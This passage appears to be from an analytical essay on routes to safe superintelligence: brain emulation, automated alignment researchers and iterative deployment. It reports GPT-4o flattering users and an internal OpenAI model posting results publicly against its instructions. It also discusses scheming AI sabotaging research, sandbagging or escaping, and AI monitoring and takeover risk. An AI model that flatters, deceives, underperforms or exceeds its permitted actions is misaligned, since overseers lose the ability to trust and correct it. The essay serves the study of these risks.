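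Computer security matters just as much. Emulations need processor time to live, so anyone who stole it would be taking their living space, and could use it to run an army of copies. Eckersley and Sandberg expected emulation to be comparatively safe if owners could protect their machines, but thought it could destabilise world politics if attackers usually won. They therefore thought that publishing the technology would make it safer if computers were secure, because no single group could monopolise it, but might make things worse if computers were deeply insecure. They leaned towards security being achievable, and so towards open research. But they were considering the danger from emulations themselves, and open research is the worst possible policy if the main danger comes from other people using the results to build AI.

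### Partial emulations and spillover

Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation requires hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (the mathematical modelling of neurons). Computational neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck. Progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI.

Critics of emulation research argue that it is harmful by default. Before researchers can emulate a whole person, they will learn to reproduce parts of the brain, such as the behavior of a neuron over long periods, a patch of cortex, or the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken. Some of those parts make humans intelligent. AI companies have more money and staff than any emulation project and are very good at finding uses for such discoveries. They could build on them years before anyone emulates a complete human, and they wouldn't need the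 parts that make a person kind or sane.

The research therefore does increasing harm as it advances, and starts to do good only when it has almost succeeded. A project that stalls three quarters of the way through has helped to build dangerous AI without producing an emulated person to help control it. Stalling is the most likely result because the brain is extremely complicated. The critics can accept everything Salamon said about finished emulations and still oppose trying to make them.

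The way researchers would complete an emulation poses a further problem. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible in the near term, so researchers will have to infer much of the activity from structure and chemistry. The obvious way to fill the gaps is machine learning, with engineers adjusting the unknown parts of the model until the whole model worked.

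It is easier to measure whether an emulation works than whether it has stayed human. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal causes, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. Each gap that engineers fill by training makes an emulation somewhat more like the diary model. The emulation might behave just like the original for half a minute but become a different person over days, because its learning rules are no longer human. Filling gaps this way makes the system more capable, but it erodes the inherited values that were the reason for building an emulation instead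 of an AI.

A project could try to avoid the spillover in several ways. It could work in secret until it had emulated a whole person, but that would take many years and many staff, some of whom could take what they knew to other jobs. Even the news that something is possible helps others do it. The project could copy brains without trying to understand them, but nearly every proposal for making emulation practical depends on understanding which details to leave out. Or it could reproduce only the fast electrical signals and ignore the slow changes behind learning. The result would be safer to publish, but it couldn't do research because it couldn't learn.

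Eth proposed speeding up the development of nanoscale probes that can watch processes inside the cells and synapses (the junctions between neurons) of a living brain. Much of the brain's processing happens there, so Eth thinks emulation will require such probes. A company building brain-like AI needs only the general principles of how the brain works. Eth concedes that the probes would help with discovering those principles too, but expects them to help emulation more. It is hard to be confident of that, because a tool that shows every synapse at work in a living brain would also be the best tool yet for discovering the principles.

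A better candidate is connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. A wiring diagram of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. It reveals much less about how the animal learned it, which is what an AI company would want to know. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain many small, specialised circuits that produce our basic drives, including the social ones, and a map would help researchers find out how those circuits work. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, and that these structures could suggest how to give AI better motives. Such maps could also bring emulation forward. If complete human wiring diagrams already existed when scientists worked out how the cortex learns, emulation might come only slightly later than brain-like AI.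 But if scientists understood the cortex before the deeper circuits, the emulations could be as intelligent as the people they were copied from and lack the drives that made those people safe.

Even the critics accept that some kinds of brain mapping may do more good than harm. They also make an exception if someone else has already extracted the brain's learning methods, since emulation research would then reveal little more about them.

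The critics admit that brain research has so far contributed little to AI. If superintelligence is two or three years away, a few hundred emulation researchers are unlikely to change its date much. The objection matters more if governments halt AI development, for instance to give enhanced humans time to work on alignment. A ban on training large AI systems might not cover neuroscience, so partial emulations could offer a way around it. Emulation research during a pause would therefore need rules about who may see the results.

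### Changing people and resetting them

A project that produces a faithful copy of a good person will be under pressure to change that person almost at once. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", software too tangled to improve in a planned way, but noted that people could still try variations, as evolution does. They would make small changes to many copies and keep those that scored best.

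A test for intelligence doesn't measure values, so values can drift while the scores go up. Leaving enough time between rounds would let the improved copies notice and correct any drift, but that works only if no competitor is moving faster. Most random changes to a brain do damage, so the process would create many broken people for every improved one, and the emulations willing to do this to copies of themselves would probably not be the cautious ones. The first people to be emulated may be unusual too. Zanichelli and colleagues describe mapping a brain's wiring as inherently destructive and carried out after death, so these people will either have died already or have volunteered to die.

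Eth expects emulations to resist becoming people they wouldn't want to be, and individually they might. But Salamon warned that competition can also eliminate values without anyone choosing to give them up, if employers can separate the skills a job needs from the rest of the personality.

Resetting is a partial and ugly remedy. The owner of an emulation could save it when it was most productive and restore that copy whenever the emulation tired or changed its mind. Salamon noted that "Big Brother" could use the same method to keep people's goals fixed, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent the most controlled versions of the plan. Whoever runs the computer can pause, copy, alter or delete the person on it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) examines the vulnerability that conscious emulations would probably have.

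In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say that a morally acceptable path has to avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that merit moral consideration. Emulation makes it particularly hard to avoid both. Its supporters trust an emulation because it is so much like a person, but that likeness is also the best reason to think it would be wrong to restart it a thousand times to see what it does. If emulations had the right to refuse, the builders could no longer do most of the testing and resetting. They could still choose candidates carefully and benefit from the emulations' speed, and Salamon thought that emulations would still have advantages such as easier coordination and a longer view of the future. If emulations had no rights, the stage might be easier to control, but a society of billions of captive minds could itself be one of the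 catastrophes that the plan is meant to prevent.

### Where emulation stands

The most advanced emulations today are of flies. Scientists have mapped every neuron in the adult fruit fly's brain, and in 2024 a group at Berkeley used the map to build a model that responds to simulated sugar much as a real fly does. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was switched off so it wouldn't interfere. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms itself, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model can't form memories. A map of a male fly's whole nervous system followed in September, and within weeks programmers were using it to play *Minecraft* and *Doom*. Pinheiro (2026) writes in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that this "is not mind uploading".

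The missing memory is a serious problem for using emulations to do alignment research, because research is largely learning. Recording neural activity is even further behind. Schons reports that nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal. The most complete recording lasted a few minutes and covered about half of the roughly 300 neurons in a tiny worm that was held still.

The cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent small animals. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to one cent for a map of a human brain to cost a billion dollars.

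The largest attempt at a human-scale brain simulation was made in 2024 at Fudan University in China. It had 86 billion simple neurons, and the researchers guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. It used 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI, and ran at one 120th of the speed of a real brain. The project in Salamon's example would need emulations about 120,000 times faster than that. Adding more chips wouldn't be enough, because the chips in the simulation spent much of their time idle, waiting for data from each other. A research staff of a thousand emulations would also need about 20 million processors, since Schons estimates that even a very simple human-scale model would need about 20,000.

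The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that plans to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a model would be closer to a simulation than to an emulation of a particular person.

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years. If that works, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so much more money could presumably speed things up. The first human emulations will probably be generic rather than copies of particular people, because researchers will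 have to combine data from many brains. That undermines much of the safety case, since nobody could choose a wise and trustworthy person to upload. Schons took up the subject hoping to make AI safer but is now less sure that emulation will help, given how fast AI is advancing.

AI might bring these dates forward. Jain and Lichtman, two leading figures in brain mapping, argue that AI will drive much of the field's further progress. Checking a single computer-traced mouse neuron by eye can take 40 hours, and a Google AI tool has already cut this human work by a factor of about 80.

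Schons doubts that gains like this will multiply through the whole process, which has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Imaging a mouse brain, for example, would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years, according to a 2023 estimate. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons, so the same method would take more than 100,000 microscope-years. Newer techniques that swell the tissue and use ordinary light microscopes should reduce this a great deal, and AI systems may well find better ones. But somebody still has to build the machines, prepare the brains, and test the method on animals before destroying a human brain to scan it. Checking whether an emulated mouse stays normal for a month takes a month if the emulation runs at the speed of a real mouse.

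AI systems able to do most of the work of developing brain emulations could probably also do alignment research. Salamon mentioned a version of the plan in which a partly controlled AI builds the emulations, which then design a more advanced AI. That may now be the most realistic route to emulation, but it puts an AI stage first. People would have to trust the AI's work on something as hard to check as a human mind, and they would need a reason to ask it for emulations instead of a direct solution to alignment.

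## The case for automated alignment researchers before superintelligence

AI systems could also work on alignment directly, rather than through emulation. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed this in 2022. Leike thought that humans might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment, but that for now they needed only a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest useful version of a product. Here it would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

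Leike expected building an automated alignment researcher to be easier than solving the whole alignment problem, because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one. A model could produce a hundred or a million proposals, and people could pick the best. The system wouldn't have to be trustworthy in every respect. It could work without access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of what it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful. Alignment research was also short of people, and such a system would let companies do more of it by spending money on computing power.

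A year later OpenAI set up its superalignment team and gave it four years to solve alignment for superintelligence in this way, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published safety plans that rely on a similar process. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls automated alignment research increasingly important if safety research is to keep up with AI that builds itself. The technical report behind it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), concludes that automating work on well-understood failures may soon be practical.

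The fullest argument for the plan comes from a series of essays that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2025. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* requires the AI system to match top human experts at every part of the work, whereas Leike only required it to be useful.

### Keeping the frontier inside the safety range

Carlsmith names three abilities that determine whether a developer can keep its capability frontier (its most powerful system) inside its safety range. Safety progress widens the range, for instance by controlling an AI's motives better or giving it fewer opportunities to do harm. Risk evaluation means knowing where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next system would fall. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next system would fall outside the range.

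Carlsmith compares developing AI safely to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. A heat lamp can melt the slime safely, but the explorers also need a torch to find it and the patience to wait while it melts. Similarly, a developer who is willing to pause but bad at assessing risk will pause at the wrong point.

Each developer has its own frontier and its own range, so one careful company isn't enough. If it publishes its safety research, it can widen its rivals' ranges as well as its own, but its rivals may still go beyond theirs.

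AI labour could in principle improve all three abilities, but Carlsmith considers alignment research its most important use.

### Two feedback loops

Automated alignment research is urgent because AI is already helping to build more capable AI. As AI improves, it does more of this work, which Carlsmith calls the capability feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an early version, in which the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its model Claude while people still choose the problems. By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26 per cent of that work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic argues that the loop could keep accelerating even if AI never learns to choose good problems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and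 fixing it, which Claude does well.

In the safety feedback loop, developers use AI they can already control to widen their safety range, which lets them safely use more capable AI to widen it further. Under Carlsmith's plan, this loop would either outpace the capabilities feedback loop or help people restrain it.

Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster, but alignment research only twice as fast because it still waits for human judgement at many points. In six months, capability researchers would get through five years of work and alignment researchers would get through one year. Each advance in capability would then be accompanied by a fifth as much safety research as it would have been without AI help.

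If alignment research also became ten times faster, the ratio would only return to where it started, which would not reassure anyone who already thought it was too low. But alignment research might speed up more than capabilities research. Its experiments often need much less computing power, so a shortage of chips should slow it less. Carlsmith notes that this could change if, for example, the usual way of training models produced schemers and researchers had to try many different ways of training models from scratch.

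Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to transform safety research but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can hold back for only a limited time, this is an attractive stage at which to do it, because the AI systems can work on safety during the delay.

AI might become dangerous before it is useful enough for alignment research, or developers might move through the stage when it is useful but not yet dangerous too quickly to get much out of it. Carlsmith also concedes that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment. Earlier pauses might make later ones easier, since governments and companies would have had some practice.

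### The dominance argument

Even someone who accepts all this might prefer to aim straight for an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that they would lose nothing by building an aligned researcher first:

1. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Some weaker systems could too, and they should be no harder to align.
2. So anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could build an aligned researcher.
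3. Anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence with human labour alone could also do it with the help of safe, expert AI researchers.
4. So the path through the researcher is open whenever the humans-only path is.

The case for building an automated alignment researcher first is a dominance argument, meaning that this staged path is at least as good as aligning a superintelligence directly in every case and better in some. It is better if humans are clever enough to build the researcher but not to align a superintelligence by themselves. Even if humans could do either, Carlsmith expects the staged path to be faster and more likely to succeed with the same money, time and staff.

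Building a helper makes sense when the task is hard, the helper would be very useful, and building it is much easier than doing the task. Inventing a robot to fold one basket of laundry, for example, wouldn't be worth it. Carlsmith thinks alignment probably meets these conditions, with an automated alignment researcher as the helper. Carlsmith doubts the objection that aligning the researcher already involves nearly all the difficulty, because superintelligence would probably bring problems of its own.

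Critics mock the plan as asking AI to do our alignment homework. Carlsmith answers that nobody complains when companies ask AI to do their capabilities or cancer research. People have long expected AI to reach superintelligence by first automating capabilities research, so it would be odd to insist that only humans do alignment research.

### What the argument leaves out

The dominance argument is convincing about which paths are possible. But total risk depends on how often attempts to follow a path end in disaster, and the argument provides much less evidence about that.

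Weaker AI systems may be easier to align, but the weakest system useful for alignment research could still be dangerous. In a 2022 statement reposted by the blogger dmm, OpenAI acknowledged that the least capable models able to help with this research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. In that case the entry risk could be almost as high as the risk of the direct route. Alignment research also requires an AI to think about human psychology and computer security, which are useful to an AI trying to escape. Carlsmith accepts this, but points out that models trained on internet text have already been exposed to both subjects.

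In terms of the break-even condition, the argument's third step gives a reason to expect a lower risk in the last step, but it leaves out the entry risk, the hazard of each year spent in the stage, and the effect on how fast everyone else moves. Leike admitted from the start that a system good at alignment research might be even better at speeding up AI in general, because the daily work is so similar. In that case, a safer path could exist, but trying to take it could still leave people with less time to complete it.

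But Carlsmith compares the plan with a humans-only path, and no leading company is on one. Carlsmith expects any AI able to seize control to be capable of expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. The direct route companies would actually take to superintelligence therefore probably passes through such AI too, so the plan doesn't add the risk of entering that stage.

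If reaching the intermediate stage adds no risk of its own, the research done there doesn't have to reduce the later risk as much. Suppose people have already built AI that can do alignment research, and face a 30 per cent risk if they go straight on to superintelligence. Spending a year on alignment research first, at a 5 per cent risk for that year, lowers total risk if it brings the risk of the last step below about 26 per cent. If the stage were a detour with its own 5 per cent entry risk, as emulation would be, the risk of the last step would have to fall below about 22.5 per cent.

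Automated researchers lose this advantage if the plan makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. It doesn't have to, since people can use for alignment research the AI labour that companies create anyway. Leike expected AI to automate machine learning research regardless, so that building an automated alignment researcher would make little difference to the pace. Carlsmith would accept some acceleration, because he thinks companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers can add only a little. That is believable for a small nonprofit but harder to accept for a leading AI company, where the rest of the staff can quickly adopt a tool that makes alignment researchers faster.

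### A chain of generations

The first automated researcher would probably help people align a somewhat more capable successor, which would help align the next, and so on until some generation could align a superintelligence. Leike has said that nobody knows how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, but that aligning the next model is a much easier problem. Proponents hope that no generation will have to judge work far beyond its own ability.

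A chain's weakness is that every link has to hold. If ten links each hold 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain holds about 90 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, that falls to about 60 per cent. A direct route with a 30 per cent risk would therefore be safer than ten links at 95 per cent, even before counting the added risk from the time they take. Ten equal links would match the direct route's risk if each failed about 3.5 per cent of the time.

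There is no reason for the links to be equally reliable, though. Later researchers may be better at alignment than earlier ones, or each new system may be harder for people to understand than the last. The trend can matter more than the starting point:

| Chance of failure at each of ten links | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% |
| 5% every time | 60% |
| 5% at first, halving each time | 90% |
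| 1% at first, growing by half each time | 27% |

Even if the first two or three links held, that could give an optimist and a pessimist almost no evidence about which of the last two rows described their situation.

A failure also needn't be final if somebody notices it and goes back a step. Suppose each of ten links in the chain fails 5 per cent of the time, but checks catch four out of five failures early enough for another try. The chain then holds about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the checks. Most of the danger is in failures that nobody catches, such as a subtly misaligned researcher that passes its fault on to its successor.

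The calculation is also a reason to keep the chain short, if that doesn't make each link much riskier. Carlsmith's argument doesn't settle how many links there should be.

### How the plan could fail

In the worst case, no amount of expert-level research can align a superintelligence, even with help from the more capable systems that research makes possible. People would then have to give up on superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers. Otherwise, Carlsmith expects the trouble to come from evaluation, scheming or a lack of resources.

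To improve an AI at a task, developers need to tell good work from bad. If they can't, they may reward the AI for flattering their prejudices or cheating on its tests, or get research that nobody can evaluate.

Research is easy to judge when it tries to improve a single number, as much capability research does. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science. Researchers run an experiment to see whether a model fakes good behaviour during training, argue about the result, and run another. Scientists have a good record of settling questions this way. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out whether a safety argument has overlooked a threat that nobody can yet test. People can only think and argue about such questions, and they are much worse at reaching agreement on them. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about alignment, who complained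 that people had spent ten years unable to decide between his views and those of the researcher Paul Christiano. That disagreement was between honest humans, and an AI might also argue dishonestly.

Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the non-experimental work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to arrive at those results. They could also have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question with a known answer and see whether a judge who didn't know the answer picked the right side. A method that worked in many such trials would deserve some trust on questions with no known answer.

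Automated alignment research might not deserve enough trust to rely on. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could ever judge new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided. But this plan only requires people to judge work at the level of the best human experts, which is far easier than judging a superintelligence's. The stakes are still higher than in capability research, since a mistake in a safety argument may leave nobody able to try again, whereas a mistake in capability research may only waste a training run.

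A scheming AI pursues a hidden goal, so it has reasons to deceive the people checking its work. It might sabotage the research, deliberately underperform, or use its access to escape or manipulate staff. The good record of ordinary science is less reassuring here, because physicists have rarely had to worry that their colleagues were deliberately sabotaging research.

The first capable automated researchers may not scheme. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and expected the first automated researchers to resemble them if they came soon. If the researchers do scheme, developers might detect it and train it out. If that fails, developers could still try to get useful research from them under very strict checks and with few opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith finds that prospect frightening and would look for another plan first. This approach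 could only be temporary, and it suits experiments better than conceptual work because other people can repeat an experiment.

**Resources.** Alignment is a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from. Making an AI good at a particular job also takes tedious engineering. Even a flawless automated researcher is little use to a company that gives it too few chips, or only a week before the next training run. Carlsmith has no clever solution to these problems, which require companies to invest and somebody to make time for the work.

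Even if automated research failed to solve alignment, it might produce clear evidence that alignment is hard. As the example with easy and hard alignment showed, knowing this can cut total risk by more than half if people are also able to stop.

### Using the researchers or handing over to them

People can use automated researchers and still take part in the research themselves. Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" only for the point where humans no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. Until then, the AI researchers might work continuously while humans read the results as they come in and step in when something looks wrong. In principle, this could continue even when the AI was much better at alignment than any human.

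In the chain example, human checks would help catch four out of five failures. After a hand-off, only other AI systems could catch them, and those systems might share the same fault. Human control would eventually weaken further in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could overpower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. A hand-off could happen before that point, and people could keep checking the systems' work after it.

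In practice, the boundary may move without anyone deciding it should. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if AI writes code faster than people can read it, and a company in a race will be tempted to remove that bottleneck. Anthropic has not handed over its research to AI, but much of the checking is already automatic, and people there see only a small fraction of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week and passes the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000 of those flagged, to a human.

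### Whether companies will spend the labour on safety

The argument so far assumes that a company with automated researchers will assign many of them to alignment, which critics doubt. AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. If a company says it can't move them to safety because a rival is close behind, it will have the same reason not to move AI researchers. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

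Companies could answer that today's systems are not yet dangerous enough to justify the switch, and promise to make it later. That promise is harder to believe because they have not kept earlier ones. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement from a campaigning group, accuses Anthropic of abandoning a commitment to pause unsafe development.

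Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-led research and development took about 12 per cent. The 6 per cent can't be compared directly with OpenAI's old promise of 20 per cent, which was a share of all the computing power the company had secured.

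The figure covers one week at one company, and it probably understates the effort because, as Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. The figure also depends on what counts as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. An auditor who followed that rule might arrive at a lower figure than the company did. Safety spending can also go to work other than the alignment research the plan needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, but that pays for watching present systems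 rather than for research on how to align the next ones.

A small share of research labour may still be enough for safety. If a company's total research labour grows a hundredfold and safety's share stays at 6 per cent, safety research grows a hundredfold too. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly alignment gets harder as systems improve, which nobody knows. More safety research would almost certainly be better, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company's figures would probably change if the leading developers coordinated to slow down.

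The extra computing power for safety research could come from customers' share instead of from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51, or from 25 to 14 if the danger is lower to begin with. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. They depend on assumptions about how much safety a given amount of research buys, but they suggest that a company could do a lot more for safety without falling behind in capabilities, if it gave less computing power to the customers who pay for the chips.

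Outsiders would need a way to check a company's claim that its automated researchers are working on alignment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. The breakdown would separate capability research from other research and include short descriptions of a random sample of the projects that the company says do not advance capabilities.

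## The case for releasing AI systems one step at a time

Iterative deployment involves the public by design, because developers learn from releasing each system. Automated researchers, by contrast, work inside a company, out of public view. OpenAI has been the main advocate of iterative deployment.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said it planned to deploy less powerful systems first and learn from running them, so that it would not have only "one shot to get it right". It said that planning was hard without trying things, because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. It also argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulations. Scott Alexander summed up the appeal in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that people can prepare better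 when change is gradual and they have concrete AI systems to think about.

### One decisive moment or a series

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained the plan's assumption that the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company had previously expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world.

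If there is one decisive moment in AI development, today's systems are too different from the one that will matter then for developers to learn much from them. Developers can only practice, by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave this kind of practice as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. If progress is continuous, the next system will resemble the present one, and the best way to prepare is to see how the present one behaves in real use. People who held these two views disagreed about whether releasing ChatGPT had set safety back or helped it.

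Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the history, replying that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to the news site The Decoder. If so, a company can release a system in steps and still delay each step until it has evidence that going further is safe.

In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks what "continuous" means. Smooth progress can still be too fast to learn from. Suppose a company releases a new system every three months. If capability doubles every year, each release is about 19 per cent more capable than the last. If it doubles every week, it doubles thirteen times between releases, although the curve is just as smooth. Iterative deployment therefore depends on progress being slow relative to how fast people can learn from a release.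 In 2023 OpenAI itself expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even if it started slowly.

The case for gradual release also depends on lessons from earlier models applying to later ones. OpenAI concedes that these lessons are "useful but not definitive," and critics think they could stop applying entirely at some threshold. MIRI objects that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence rests on unproven assumptions, and says the company should take responsibility for proving them.

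### Four benefits and what they require

Some faults appear only in wide use, because testers can't try everything that hundreds of millions of people will. Suppose a fault shows up in one conversation in a million. A test on 10,000 conversations has a 1 per cent chance of catching it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if each had just one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 500 times a week. Releasing an intermediate system this widely makes superintelligence safer only if somebody notices those cases, the harm is survivable, the next system would otherwise have shared the fault, and there is no easier way to find it.

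Society and the law can adapt between releases if the gaps are long enough. Users adapt within months, but legislatures often take years. Adaptation doesn't always protect people. OpenAI noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. This adaptation made the product's flaws more dangerous.

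A released system also gives decision-makers evidence they can check for themselves, instead of forecasts or a company's assurances. This helps only if dangerous tendencies first appear in a mild form and governments can respond.

Finally, frequent small steps might prevent an overhang by putting new chips and methods to use as they arrive. This is a benefit only if holding back would cause a larger jump later, rather than just delaying progress.

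### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, newer data, and changes to memory. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

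Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

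The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases:

- Faults such as deception or an unreliable personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the numbers look good.
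- Release tests include sycophancy.
- Some users may be able to try a model early and give feedback before launch.
- The company announces small updates too, with their known limitations.

This is a real example of the feedback loop that advocates describe, and OpenAI found and undid the fault in less than a week. But the company could have learned most of the lesson before the release. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, so it could have written the test beforehand. A larger trial of the same kind might not have helped, because the trial mainly measured whether users liked the model, and they did.

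OpenAI could not easily have learned in advance how far to trust its own process. A company that has never had an embarrassing failure may not let a tester's vague unease stop a launch. The lesson was valuable, though it took a failed launch to learn it, and the conditions were unusually favorable. The fault was obvious within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the model because it ran on the company's own computers.

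### Cheaper ways to learn

OpenAI has since developed a method that gives some of the benefits of release without releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write one instead. They count how often the new replies show undesired behaviour. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of such behaviour across about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from models between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted 92 per cent of the time whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The models also suspected they were being tested about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, which isn't true of traditional tests.

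A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would have about a 73 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of that size, though someone would still have to recognise it. The method depends on past releases for its conversations. It also captures only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a person changes over weeks of talking to the model. Such changes were part of the problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had.

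Developers can explore a model's new abilities by first giving it to a few of their own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole course of its work, whereas earlier safeguards had looked at single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

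OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and it is. But because the public wasn't involved, the case supports working in small steps more than releasing each step to everyone.

Even this limited use had an effect that nobody could undo. The model had found a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. It was supposed to share its results only inside the company, but it posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model that an outside firm was testing on the contest. The leak was minor, but it shows how knowledge can spread from a trial meant to stay internal.

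### Review before staff use and before release

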